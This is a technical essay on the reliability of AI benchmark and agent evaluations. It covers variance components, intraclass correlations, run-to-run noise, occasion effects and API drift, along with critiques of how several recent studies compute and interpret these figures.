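*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes the opposite choice, treating 42 systems as the objects of measurement and the AI judges that score their answers as a facet. *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (AIMS Foundations, 2026) also treats models as the persons.

Anand counts Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, among the item studies, which seems only half right. In Messing's safety data, each item is one fixed answer by one of four chatbots. The item variance therefore mixes differences between the chatbots with noise in each chatbot's own answers, since each chatbot answered each prompt only once. But Messing's final result is the standard error of an average over items, which treats item variance as error. This is a third kind of figure, distinct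 from a reliability coefficient for items or for systems.

Coefficients with different objects of measurement cannot be compared, even when the same kind of AI judge produced the scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an ICC of .77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which measures how consistently the judge gives the same answer the same mark. Anand's coefficient of .46, for one judge and 30 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, measures how well the marks separate the 42 systems. A judge whose marks were repeatable but about the same for every system could score high on the first and near zero on the second.

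A coefficient can also measure something other than what its reader assumes. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a single judge marks a bank of responses on several yes/no criteria, and KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no scores, is 0.52. This value mostly describes the bank of responses rather than the judge's reliability. One judge with one prompt supplies no variance between scorers, so a scorer who made no errors would get the same value.

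### What counts as one system

Once systems are the objects of measurement, the evaluator must define what counts as a different system. Anand's 42 systems are 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between systems is between configurations of the same model. With one judge and unlimited items, the coefficient could reach .600 for systems but only .404 for models.

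Even .404 is generous for many uses. It matches a calculation that removes the configuration variance from the signal without adding it to the error:

$$\frac{0.443\times .600}{0.443\times .600+.400}=.40$$

That suits a model whose score is an average over many configurations. If the evaluator tests each model in only one, the configuration variance belongs in the error, and the same calculation gives about .27. A company choosing between finished products can use the figure for systems, but someone who claims that one model is better than another needs a figure for models.

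The same question arises for settings such as reasoning effort. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 71% to 87% of questions correctly at low effort, depending on the date, and 89% to 97% at high effort. The two settings are better treated as two systems than as one system under two conditions.

A model's name may not identify the object being measured either. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on the same prediction task. At one point GPT-4o's error differed from its average by 43%, which the researchers traced to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. An endpoint is the address users send requests to, and the provider can put a new version of the model behind it. This is like replacing the person in an EEG study, so the scores before and after the change belong to two different objects.

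### The mapping

| EEG study | AI evaluation | Place in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model or system | Object of measurement |
| Stimulus | Item | Crossed with models |
| Version of the task | Prompt template | Crossed with models and items |
| Trial | Run | Nested in each model × item × template cell |
| Session | API date, hardware or environment state | Crossed with models if all take part in each session, otherwise nested in them |

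In an AI evaluation, the model takes the place of the person. A leaderboard is supposed to show differences between models, so those differences are the signal. Models have one advantage over people as objects of measurement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that models and benchmark questions have a global identity, so different laboratories can test the same model on the same questions. This is like being able to repeat an experiment anywhere on the same subjects. The disadvantages are that there are few models and many are related.

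Benchmark items take the place of the stimuli in an ERP task. The tones in an ERP task are often nearly identical, so treating them as interchangeable trials loses little. Benchmark items range from trivial to impossible, and every model gets the same ones. An analyst who merged items and runs into one kind of "trial" would count differences in item difficulty as noise. In the invented benchmark, this would raise the standard error of a 200-item score from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

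**The prompt template stands for the version of the task.** Two laboratories can test the same ability with slightly different instructions, and two evaluators can word the same question differently. The evaluator has to decide which wordings are acceptable. Kishore's rule is that a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion is a different instrument, so the templates should vary only in features that do not matter to the construct, such as the order of the descriptors or the requested output format. Near-identical paraphrases, however, make the prompt variance look smaller than it is. *Knowledge without Wisdom* samples more broadly from common strategies, using plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that imitate document retrieval. A prompt variance estimated from these strategies covers a wider range of prompts than one estimated from Kishore's paraphrases,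 so the two should not be compared as if they measured the same sensitivity.

A run in an AI evaluation stands for a trial. Both are repetitions under unchanged conditions, and averaging reduces the noise in both. But Wang notes that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times. If the model keeps nothing between calls, its earlier runs do not affect later ones.

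The amount of run noise depends on settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores came from setting the temperature to 0.7. A run variance estimated at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

**API date, hardware or environment state can stand for session.** Just as fatigue can affect all of a person's trials in one session, a faulty server, a silently updated model or a test machine with too little memory can affect all the runs that share it. The evaluator has to check whether these conditions produce a session effect.

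Some evaluations also have a judge, who takes the place of the rater in a writing test and adds one more crossed facet.

### Why runs have no main effect

Items and runs both come with numbers, but the numbers mean different things. Item 3 is one question that all models answer. Run 3 of model A has nothing in common with run 3 of model B, or even with run 3 of model A on the next item. With $m$ for the model, $i$ for the item, $t$ for the template and $r$ for the run, the score is

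$$X_{mitr}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_i+\nu_t+\nu_{mi}+\nu_{mt}+\nu_{it}+\nu_{mit}+\nu_{r:mit}$$

In the last term, runs are nested within their cell, the combination of one model, one item and one template, so the equation has no term $\nu_r$. Anand and Kishore both write their statistical models this way, and the AIMS Foundations software also nests repetitions within the cell.

This is right because shuffling the run numbers within each cell would not change the information in the data, so it should not change the estimated components. They do change under a crossed model, because it compares everything labelled "run 1" with everything labelled "run 2".

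The aiEvalR guide crosses runs in this way. Its simulated data include one shift for all first runs and another for all second runs, and these shifts apply equally to every case, prompt and model. The software is meant to recover their variance. Independent sampling cannot produce such shifts in real data, so an analyst who fits a run effect will get an estimate that differs from zero only by chance, unless the run numbers correspond to a real difference in conditions. If all first runs took place on Monday and all second runs on Thursday, the run effect is an occasion effect, and the evaluator should store the date in its own column and analyse it as an occasion.

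*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses a two-way ICC across 50 repeated trials, which also treats the trial number as a shared column. This does little harm if the columns do not differ systematically.

With only one run per cell, $\nu_{r:mit}$ is confounded with the three-way interaction $\nu_{mit}$. The AIMS Foundations software marks the residual as unidentifiable in that case, and Anand collected three repetitions per cell to avoid the problem.

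### Testing for an occasion effect

Unlike a person, a model with fixed weights and no memory between calls has no good or bad days of its own. One pass over 200 items is 200 separate draws, so a lucky answer on one item does not make a correct answer on the next more likely. A model-by-occasion effect can exist only if the calls within a pass share some condition that affects their scores.

This gives a prediction that the evaluator can check. Let $v_i$ be the variance of one model's runs on item $i$, and $\bar v$ the average of $v_i$ over the $n$ items. If the runs are independent across items, the variances add, and the variance of the pass means is

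$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{pass mean})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i=\frac{\bar v}{n}$$

Differences in item difficulty do not add to the variance of a model's score between passes, because each pass contains the same items. That variance is $\bar v/n$, the mean run variance divided by the number of items. With a run variance of 0.070 and 200 items, it is 0.00035, so the score should vary from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the score varies clearly more than that, something has moved many items in the same direction at once. An occasion effect with variance $\sigma^2_o$ raises the total variance to $\bar v/n+\sigma^2_o$, so subtracting $\bar v/n$ from the observed variance gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_o$.

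Wang derives the same equality and adds the condition that the random seed must act on each question separately. Training seeds violate this condition because changing the seed changes the model that answers every question. An evaluation script can also violate it, for example by drawing one random set of worked examples at the start of a pass and showing it with every question.

The two sides of the equation differ greatly in precision. Wang simulated 100 coin-flip questions with five runs each and estimated the variance of the pass means both ways. The estimate from the five pass means was about 500 times as variable as the one from the question-level results. The question-level results therefore give a good estimate of the expected noise, but estimating the observed spread well takes many passes.

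| Passes | Standard deviation that chance exceeds one time in twenty | Occasion effect (standard deviation) that the test misses more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

These values apply to the example with an expected standard deviation of 1.9 points. They come from the chi-squared distribution. If the pass means are roughly normal, the ratio of observed to expected variance follows this distribution when multiplied by one less than the number of passes. Five passes can reveal a serious disturbance but may miss a moderate one.

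The test also misses changes that raise scores on some items and lower them on others, because these largely cancel in the mean. To detect them, the evaluator needs at least two runs per item on each occasion, and can then compare each item's differences between occasions with its differences within an occasion.

### Looking for occasion effects in published data

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, report an occasion effect. They sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They concluded that daily and weekly rhythms, perhaps due to server load, account for about 20% of the variance in its average performance.

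Their own figures do not support this. Single scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.260, so the means of ten independent answers should have a variance of $0.260^2/10=0.0068$. The powers of the six reported rhythms add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the variance of the means, the total variance is $0.00139/0.203=0.0069$, almost exactly what independent runs would produce. If the rhythms added to the run noise, the total would be about 0.0082. A variance estimated from about 700 batches has a chance error of only about 5%, so the data fit 0.0068 much better.

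Most of the six rhythms may be due to chance. Tschisgale and Wulff tested each of close to 90 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about four should have passed by chance. The data could still contain a weak rhythm, with a standard deviation below about two points.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 105 everyday tests once a day for two weeks in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, swapped places on some days, and the paper suggests that models "may both progress and degrade" after release. It did not compare the swaps with run noise. With a run variance of 0.070, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points for a daily score and 3.7 points for the difference between two models. A model that was truly one point better would then come second on about four days in ten, even if neither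 model changed.

The two DeepSeek models' scores fluctuated most in GardenBench, but these models were run on only the text suites, about a third of the tests. That alone would make their run noise about 1.7 times as large as if they had been run on all the tests. Several runs per test on the same day would show whether their scores fluctuate more than the smaller number of tests explains.

**API drift.** Methods that examine more than whether answers are right or wrong give better evidence of real changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a less than 2% chance of changing during a week-long evaluation and about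 a 20% chance over three months. The researchers did not measure how much these changes would affect benchmark scores.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. None occurred on OpenAI's own endpoints, which included the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff used in the same months. The lack of changes there does not rule out a daily rhythm, since the method compares one 24-hour window with the next.

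Some faults affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and that nobody detected for weeks. If the affected answers had been 20 points less accurate, a benchmark score would have dropped by 3.2 points. With run noise of 1.9 points, one pass would not have shown that drop clearly.

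Differences between dates in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* suggest a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort ranged over 16 points across four dates with an unchanged set-up. With 100 independent answers per date, chance would typically give a range of about 8 points. The study's remedy is to send both requests in a comparison to the service at the same time, so that they share its state. Benchmarks can similarly interleave all models within each session, so that a shift affecting every model equally doesn't change the ranking. If each model is tested on a different date, the comparison includes all of the occasion variance.

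A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding errors, which can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. The result therefore depends on which other requests arrive at the same time.

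Batch composition is a source of run noise because each request is processed in a new batch. The accuracy spreads in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) are consistent with noise that is independent across problems. Across hardware and batch settings, two small reasoning models in a common 16-bit number format had standard deviations of 3.9 to 8.4 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. A shift shared by all problems would not shrink as their number grows, while the spread from independent changes would shrink by a factor of about four between 30 and 500 problems. It would shrink more if the longer test had a smaller share of problems that the model only sometimes solves.

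The same arithmetic applies to agents, which solve a task through many steps in a software environment. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between single passes at temperature zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points requires a run variance of $500\times0.015^2=0.11$. The variance of a pass/fail score can be as high as 0.25, so run noise could account for a spread of this size without any occasion effect.

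The computer on which an agent works affects every task in a pass. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Anthropic, 2026) compared set-ups with different resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and reports a 6-point gap between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day but did not measure this. Running more passes on the same machine cannot average out the effect of a resource limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead adopts Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources, then choosing limits that do not alter the scores.

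Environments can also change after a benchmark's release, when outside software that its tasks depend on is updated. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found this and other defects in an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. The order of 19 agents hardly changed after the repairs (rank correlation .958), but their scores rose by up to 12 points, so comparing one agent's old score with another's new one could be badly wrong.

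The service used to access a model seems to matter less, at least for judging. Anand included the same judge twice, through two different services. The disagreement due to the service was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between different current judges.

### Cached answers

The estimate of run noise is valid only if the model generates a new answer for each repetition. Anand sent each judging request three times through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to the model providers. The gateway stored responses and returned the stored copy for repeated requests. At first, 99.8% of the repeated cells contained byte-identical answers and the run variance came out as zero, which could have been mistaken for perfect consistency in the judges.

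Caching leaves the run noise in the scores but moves it into another variance component, because every run repeats one stored random draw. In the invented benchmark, the estimated run variance would fall from 0.070 to 0, and the model-by-item variance would rise from 0.045 to 0.115. The predicted error variance for a single pass over 200 items would still be correct, at 0.115/200. But the D-study would predict no gain from further runs, although five real runs per item would cut the error variance almost in half. Repeated passes would also give identical scores, so even a difference of a tenth of a point would look reliable.

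Repeated runs can give identical answers because a cache returned copies or because the model is deterministic, like one judge in *LLM Judges as Raters* that gave the same scores every time at temperature zero. Anand recognized the copies by their response identifiers, because a provider assigns a new one to each genuine response. Evaluators who log the identifier and time of every call can find the copies, switch off the cache and collect the runs again.

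## Computing an intraclass correlation from repeated runs

The simplest ICC that evaluators compute from repeated runs needs data from only one agent. The agent attempts every task (the usual name for an item in agent benchmarks) several times, and the ICC is the share of the variance in its scores that lies between tasks. It was .66 in the previous section's invented benchmark. The object of measurement is the task, so this ICC does not measure how well a benchmark separates models.

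### The calculation

Suppose the agent makes $T$ runs at each of $n$ tasks.

1. Average the runs of each task to get its task mean.
2. Compute the variance of the runs within each task, dividing by $T-1$, and average these variances over the tasks. This is the within-task variance $\hat\sigma^2_w$.
3. Compute the variance of the $n$ task means, dividing by $n-1$. Call it $S^2$.
4. Subtract $\hat\sigma^2_w/T$ from $S^2$ to get the between-task variance, and form the ratio:

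$$\hat\sigma^2_b=S^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2_w}{T},\qquad \text{ICC(1)}=\frac{\hat\sigma^2_b}{\hat\sigma^2_b+\hat\sigma^2_w}$$

The subtraction removes the run noise left in the task means. Even if all tasks were equally hard for the agent, their means over $T$ runs would differ by chance, with variance $\sigma^2_w/T$. Liljequist and colleagues derive the same estimate from the mean squares of an analysis of variance.

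Here is a small invented case with pass/fail scores:

| Task | Four runs | Mean | Variance of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The within-task variance is 0.100 and the variance of the task means is 0.206. The between-task variance is then $0.206-0.100/4=0.181$, and the ICC is $0.181/0.281=.64$. The ICC is also the expected correlation between the task results of two separate passes.

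The one-way form is appropriate because runs are nested within tasks. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* used the same form and estimated the two variances with a mixed-effects model, which also handles missing data and so is useful when some runs crash.

Evaluators should decide beforehand how to score runs that never finish. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of several hundred agent configurations five times on four scientific tasks, and 42% of configuration-task pairs finished in some runs but not others. They gave unfinished runs no score. Counting them as failures would have included this inconsistency in the within-task variance.

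*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) includes a full table of repeated runs, so readers can check its ICC. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 26 physics-engineering tasks three times each, with each attempt scored from 0 to 1. The variance of the task means is 0.0506 and the within-task variance is 0.0036, which gives an ICC of .93. The paper reports the consistency form of the ICC, which is also .93, as expected if the runs share no conditions that affect their scores.

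### The GAIA and FRAMES study

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (December 2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues proposed reporting this ICC next to accuracy. They tested agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has short-answer questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning and tools, and the researchers used all 165 questions in its validation set. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and they sampled 50 at random. The agents mostly ran 64 times on each question. Another model, o4-mini, marked the answers right or wrong, and runs longer than two minutes counted as wrong.

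The table shows the GAIA results for two models with web search. The last column follows from the two before it, since $\sigma^2_w=\sigma^2_b(1-\text{ICC})/\text{ICC}$.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Between-question variance | Within-question variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | .561 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | .774 | 0.185 | 0.054 |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | .662 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
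| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | .745 | 0.187 | 0.064 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | .304 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | .629 | 0.160 | 0.094 |

On FRAMES, the ICCs of eight set-ups ranged from .496 for GPT-5 with search to .735 for GPT-4o with search. A "deep research" agent built on o4-mini, run only eight times per question, had ICCs of .66 on 100 FRAMES questions and .62 on GAIA.

Mustahsan and colleagues put the most emphasis on their results for GAIA's third level. GPT-4o's ICC there is .304, which means that about 70% of the variance in its scores is run-to-run noise, so they call single-run results essentially unreliable. GPT-5's ICC is twice as high, and they take this as a sign that it is more consistent and that its gain in accuracy is genuine.

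The within-question variances contradict the claim about consistency. GPT-5's variance was more than twice GPT-4o's, which was low because GPT-4o nearly always failed. If an agent passes a question with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the run variance. On average, two runs at the same Level 3 question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5.

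### Too few runs inflate the uncorrected ICC

The published ICCs fall as the number of runs grows. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, based on where the ICCs level off. They explain that estimates from few runs overstate the differences between questions. They do, but only because the formula uses the variance of the task means, $S^2$, as the between-task variance and skips the subtraction in step 4.

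The correction needs only the published ICC and the number of runs:

$$r=\frac{\text{ICC}}{1-\text{ICC}}-\frac{1}{T},\qquad \text{corrected ICC}=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

| GAIA level and model | Published, 2 runs | Corrected, 2 runs | Published, 64 runs | Corrected, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o | .648 | .573 | .561 | .558 |
| 1, GPT-5 | .797 | .774 | .774 | .773 |
| 2, GPT-4o | .706 | .655 | .662 | .660 |
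| 2, GPT-5 | .774 | .745 | .745 | .744 |
| 3, GPT-4o | .428 | .199 | .304 | .296 |
| 3, GPT-5 | .686 | .628 | .629 | .627 |

In five of the six rows, the correction removes nearly all of the difference between 2 runs and 64. The recommended trial counts therefore mostly reflect how many runs it takes for the bias to become small, and an evaluator who subtracts $\hat\sigma^2_w/T$ does not need that many runs to reduce it. A corrected ICC from two runs is still noisy, so the value from a single pair of runs would usually be further from the 64-run value than these figures are.

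The number of tasks limits the precision of an ICC more than the number of runs does. The usual large-sample approximation for its standard error, which assumes roughly normal scores and is therefore only a guide for pass/fail data, is

$$SE\approx\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\rho)\,(1+(T-1)\rho)}{\sqrt{T(T-1)(n-1)}}$$

For GPT-4o on the 26 Level 3 questions, this gives a standard error of 0.18 with 2 runs, 0.08 with 8 and 0.06 with 64, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.06. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend aiming for 0.03, which at this ICC requires about 100 questions, regardless of how many times the agent attempts each one. Their formula for the standard error gives 0.0035 for the same data. It has an extra factor of $n$ and the squared $F$ statistic in the denominator, so evaluators who rely on it will think they have reached the target when they are far from it.

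### Repeated runs are not independent evidence

The study also contains two incompatible formulas for the error of an accuracy score. The first is the binomial standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(nT)}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the accuracy. It treats 64 runs at one question as if they were runs at 64 different questions. The second allows for differences between questions:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2_b}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_w}{nT}$$

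Only the second term shrinks as the number of runs grows. For example, the binomial formula would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 points for GPT-4o's score of 22.7% on Level 1, but Mustahsan and colleagues report ±8.7 points, in line with their second formula.

The two formulas agree at one run per question. With $T$ runs per question, the binomial variance is too small by a factor of $1+(T-1)\,\text{ICC}$. For GPT-4o on Level 1 that factor is 36, so the agent's 3,392 attempts estimate its accuracy about as precisely as one attempt at each of 94 different questions would.

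This reasoning treats the questions as a sample from a larger set. If only these 53 questions matter, the first term drops out and the interval is ±0.9 points. The binomial interval of ±1.4 is wrong in both cases. For Sonnet 5.5's mean score of 0.316, Momeni and colleagues report an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 with the 26 tasks held fixed, and 0.230 to 0.400 with the tasks resampled as well.

### A better agent can have a lower ICC

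An accuracy improvement can be trustworthy even if ICC does not improve, contrary to Mustahsan and colleagues' advice that, when replacing one agent in a larger system, "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves". For example, suppose agent A passes 90% of its tasks every time and each of the other 10% half the time. Agent B passes each task in one half of its set 90% of the time and each task in the other half 10% of the time.

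| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Within-task variance | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| Between-task variance | 0.0225 | 0.160 |
| ICC | .47 | .64 |
| Two runs at a task agree | 95% | 82% |
| Five runs at a task all agree | 91% | 59% |

Replacing B with A nearly doubles accuracy and cuts run-to-run noise by more than two thirds, but the ICC falls from .64 to .47, so under the rule the buyer should distrust the improvement.

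In the FRAMES results, GPT-5 with search was 13.8 points more accurate than GPT-4o with search, but its ICC was lower, at .50 against .74. Its runs were also noisier, with a run-to-run variance of 0.089 against 0.063. But with 64 runs on each of 50 questions, run noise gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of only 0.7 points, so the gain on these questions is far too large to be explained by run noise. Whether it extends to other FRAMES questions depends on how much the gain varies from question to question, which neither ICC measures.

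The same goes for GAIA's third level, where GPT-5 gained 37.6 points. Even with a single run per question, run noise would give that difference a standard error of about 7 points. The gain is credible because it is large compared with its standard error, and a fall in the ICC would not have made it less credible.

### Ceiling effects

For pass/fail scores, the total variance depends only on the accuracy $\mu$. With many tasks, the ICC is therefore approximately

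$$\text{ICC}\approx1-\frac{\sigma^2_w}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The denominator is largest at 50% accuracy, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. Near either end, even a small amount of run noise is a large share of the total variance. An agent that passes every task 99% of the time has an ICC of zero, although two of its runs agree 98% of the time. The same effect explains GPT-4o's low ICC on Level 3, where its accuracy is low.

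Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, reject the ICC because, they say, it "breaks down under ceiling effects common in well-behaved agents". They give no data for this, but the formula supports the claim. They use two other measures. The *within-case standard deviation* is the spread of repeated scores for one case, averaged over cases, and they accept values up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Decision consistency* is the share of cases in which all repetitions get the same pass/fail verdict.

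They had AI judges score the same stored records of two data-analysis agents five times, so these measures describe noise in the judges' scoring rather than in the agents' performance. Judges that saw the agent's full record had an average within-case standard deviation of 0.053 and a decision consistency of 82%. For judges that saw mainly the text of the answers, the figures were 0.025 and 92%.

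The two measures can give conflicting results. If a judge's scores for an answer average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the pass mark is 0.50, each verdict is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, and five verdicts are identical only 6% of the time. An answer with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets five identical verdicts about 89% of the time, although its scores vary three times as much. Zhang and colleagues saw this in judgments of whether answers were faithful to the data. The text-based scores were stable but close to the pass mark, and for two of the three judge models, only about two thirds of the cases got the same verdict all five times.

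**Averaging the spread.** Zhang and colleagues average the standard deviations of the cases. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes, teaches the more usual method, which is to average the variances and then take the square root. The two methods give very different results if the noise is concentrated in a few tasks. The average standard deviation is 0.05 for Agent A and 0.039 in the Sonnet 5.5 data, while the square root of the average variance is 0.16 and 0.060 respectively. Only the average variance can go into the formulas for the error of a benchmark score. In the Sonnet 5.5 data it is 0.0036. Dividing that by the 26 tasks and taking the square root gives a predicted standard deviation of 0.012 for the overall score between passes, and Momeni and colleagues observed 0.011.

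Decision consistency depends on the number of runs. Agent B's consistency is 82% with two runs and 59% with five, so the figure means little unless the paper also gives the number of runs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that avoids this dependence, at least in principle. Its measure, outcome consistency, is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's pass rate on a task. This equals $1-\sigma^2_w/0.25$, which is the ICC formula with the denominator fixed at its maximum. Agent A, the steadier of the two, scores .90, and Agent B scores .64. The estimate is too high when runs are few, because the observed pass rate on a task with a true pass rate of one half will rarely be exactly one half. With five runs, such a task scores .20 on average instead of 0. Dividing by $T-1$ instead of $T$, the number of runs,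 when computing the within-task variance removes this bias.

None of these measures reflects accuracy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a framework of fixed text-matching rules had perfect decision consistency, yet it marked all 72 test cases as failures when only 33 were. Sonnet 5.5 scored zero on three of its design tasks in all three runs, which also counts as perfect consistency. Evaluators should therefore always report accuracy alongside consistency.

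### Dependence on the set of tasks

The per-agent ICC depends on the choice of tasks, just as a test's reliability depends on who takes it. A benchmark designer can raise the ICC by adding tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. Sonnet 5.5's ICC on the 16 design tasks is .93, but it would be .89 without the three tasks the model never solved.

Verbal labels for the ICC are therefore not very informative about an agent. Mustahsan and colleagues call values below .50 poor, .50 to .75 moderate and .75 or more good, following Koo and Li's (2016) *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. By these bands, Agent A's ICC would be poor and Agent B's moderate. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* adds that the bands apply only with at least 30 varied objects of measurement, and GAIA's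 third level has 26 questions.

The ICC can be low even when scores are far from the ceiling, if the objects being compared differ little. Wiedmann and colleagues computed one-way ICCs with the agent's configuration as the object. On a set of 152 astronomy questions, the ICC was .29 for all finished runs and .07 after they excluded the 5% that made no genuine attempt. Almost every run had relied on the same weak specialist model for its answers, so the configurations all scored about the same. With an ICC of .07, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 54 runs per configuration to reach a reliability of .80. So many runs are needed because the configurations hardly differ, which does not mean that the agent was especially erratic.

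### Uses of the per-agent ICC

The coefficient is most useful to someone who wants to know which tasks an agent can solve. If an agent passes a task once, the chance that it will pass the same task again is

$$\mu+\text{ICC}\,(1-\mu)$$

For GPT-5 on GAIA's first level, this is 91%. For GPT-4o on the third level it is 34%, so a developer who saw GPT-4o solve a hard question once should not assume it can do so reliably. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the number of runs needed to sort tasks by difficulty for each agent. For a reliability of .80, GPT-5 needs 2 runs per question on the first level and GPT-4o needs 10 on the third.

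The ICC can also show which of two agents is more consistent if they have the same accuracy on the same tasks, because the denominator $\mu(1-\mu)$ is equal for both. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two evaluations with 73% accuracy and ICCs of .66 and .30. The within-task variances are about 0.07 and 0.14, so the lower ICC does mean noisier behaviour here. When accuracies differ, the within-task variance is a better measure of consistency.

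## Estimating variance components from models, items, prompts and runs

The per-agent ICC describes one agent working with one prompt. An evaluator has to vary the models, items and prompt templates in a single G-study, with repeated runs, to learn how much of the variance in benchmark scores comes from each and how much from chance.

### The full model

Suppose every model $m$ answers every item $i$ under every template $t$ several times. The statistical model given earlier for $X_{mitr}$ splits each score into seven effects, from $\nu_m$ to the three-way interaction $\nu_{mit}$, plus a run residual $\nu_{r:mit}$, each with its own variance component. The table gives invented values for these components on a pass/fail benchmark where models average 70%. They add up to 0.210, the variance of a pass/fail score with that mean ($0.7\times0.3$).

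| Component | Value | Share | A large value means that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.0100 | 4.8% | some models are better than others overall |
| Item | 0.0800 | 38.1% | some items are harder for all models |
| Template | 0.0005 | 0.2% | some templates raise or lower all models' scores |
| Model × item | 0.0400 | 19.0% | different models find different items hard |
| Model × template | 0.0010 | 0.5% | a template suits some models better than others |
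| Item × template | 0.0020 | 1.0% | a template makes certain items harder for all models |
| Model × item × template | 0.0065 | 3.1% | a model stumbles on an item only in a certain wording |
| Run | 0.0700 | 33.3% | a model's result changes when nothing else does |

As before, only the interactions with the model and the run noise can change a ranking.

The model × item component has a standard deviation of 0.20, so a model's pass rate on an item typically lies about 20 percentage points from what the model's average and the item's difficulty would predict. One possible cause, which Stanford AIMS Lab mentions, is that the model has memorized the question. These deviations differ from item to item and largely average out on a long benchmark. The variance of their average falls from 0.040 with one item to 0.0002 with 200.

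The model × template component is 40 times smaller, but all items in a pass share it. If a template requires an answer format that one model handles badly, that model loses points throughout the benchmark, and adding items does not reduce the loss. The component's standard deviation is 3.2 points for one model's score and 4.5 points for the difference between two models. Two equally good models tested with one template would be more than 4.5 points apart about one time in three, even on a benchmark of unlimited length.

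Stanford AIMS Lab lists the same seven components for models, items and raters. A benchmark with both templates and judges has 15 components plus the run residual, because the fourth factor can interact with every combination of the other three. *Knowledge without Wisdom* fits a variance-components model of this size to classroom transcripts, rating items, language models and prompts.

### A worked G-study

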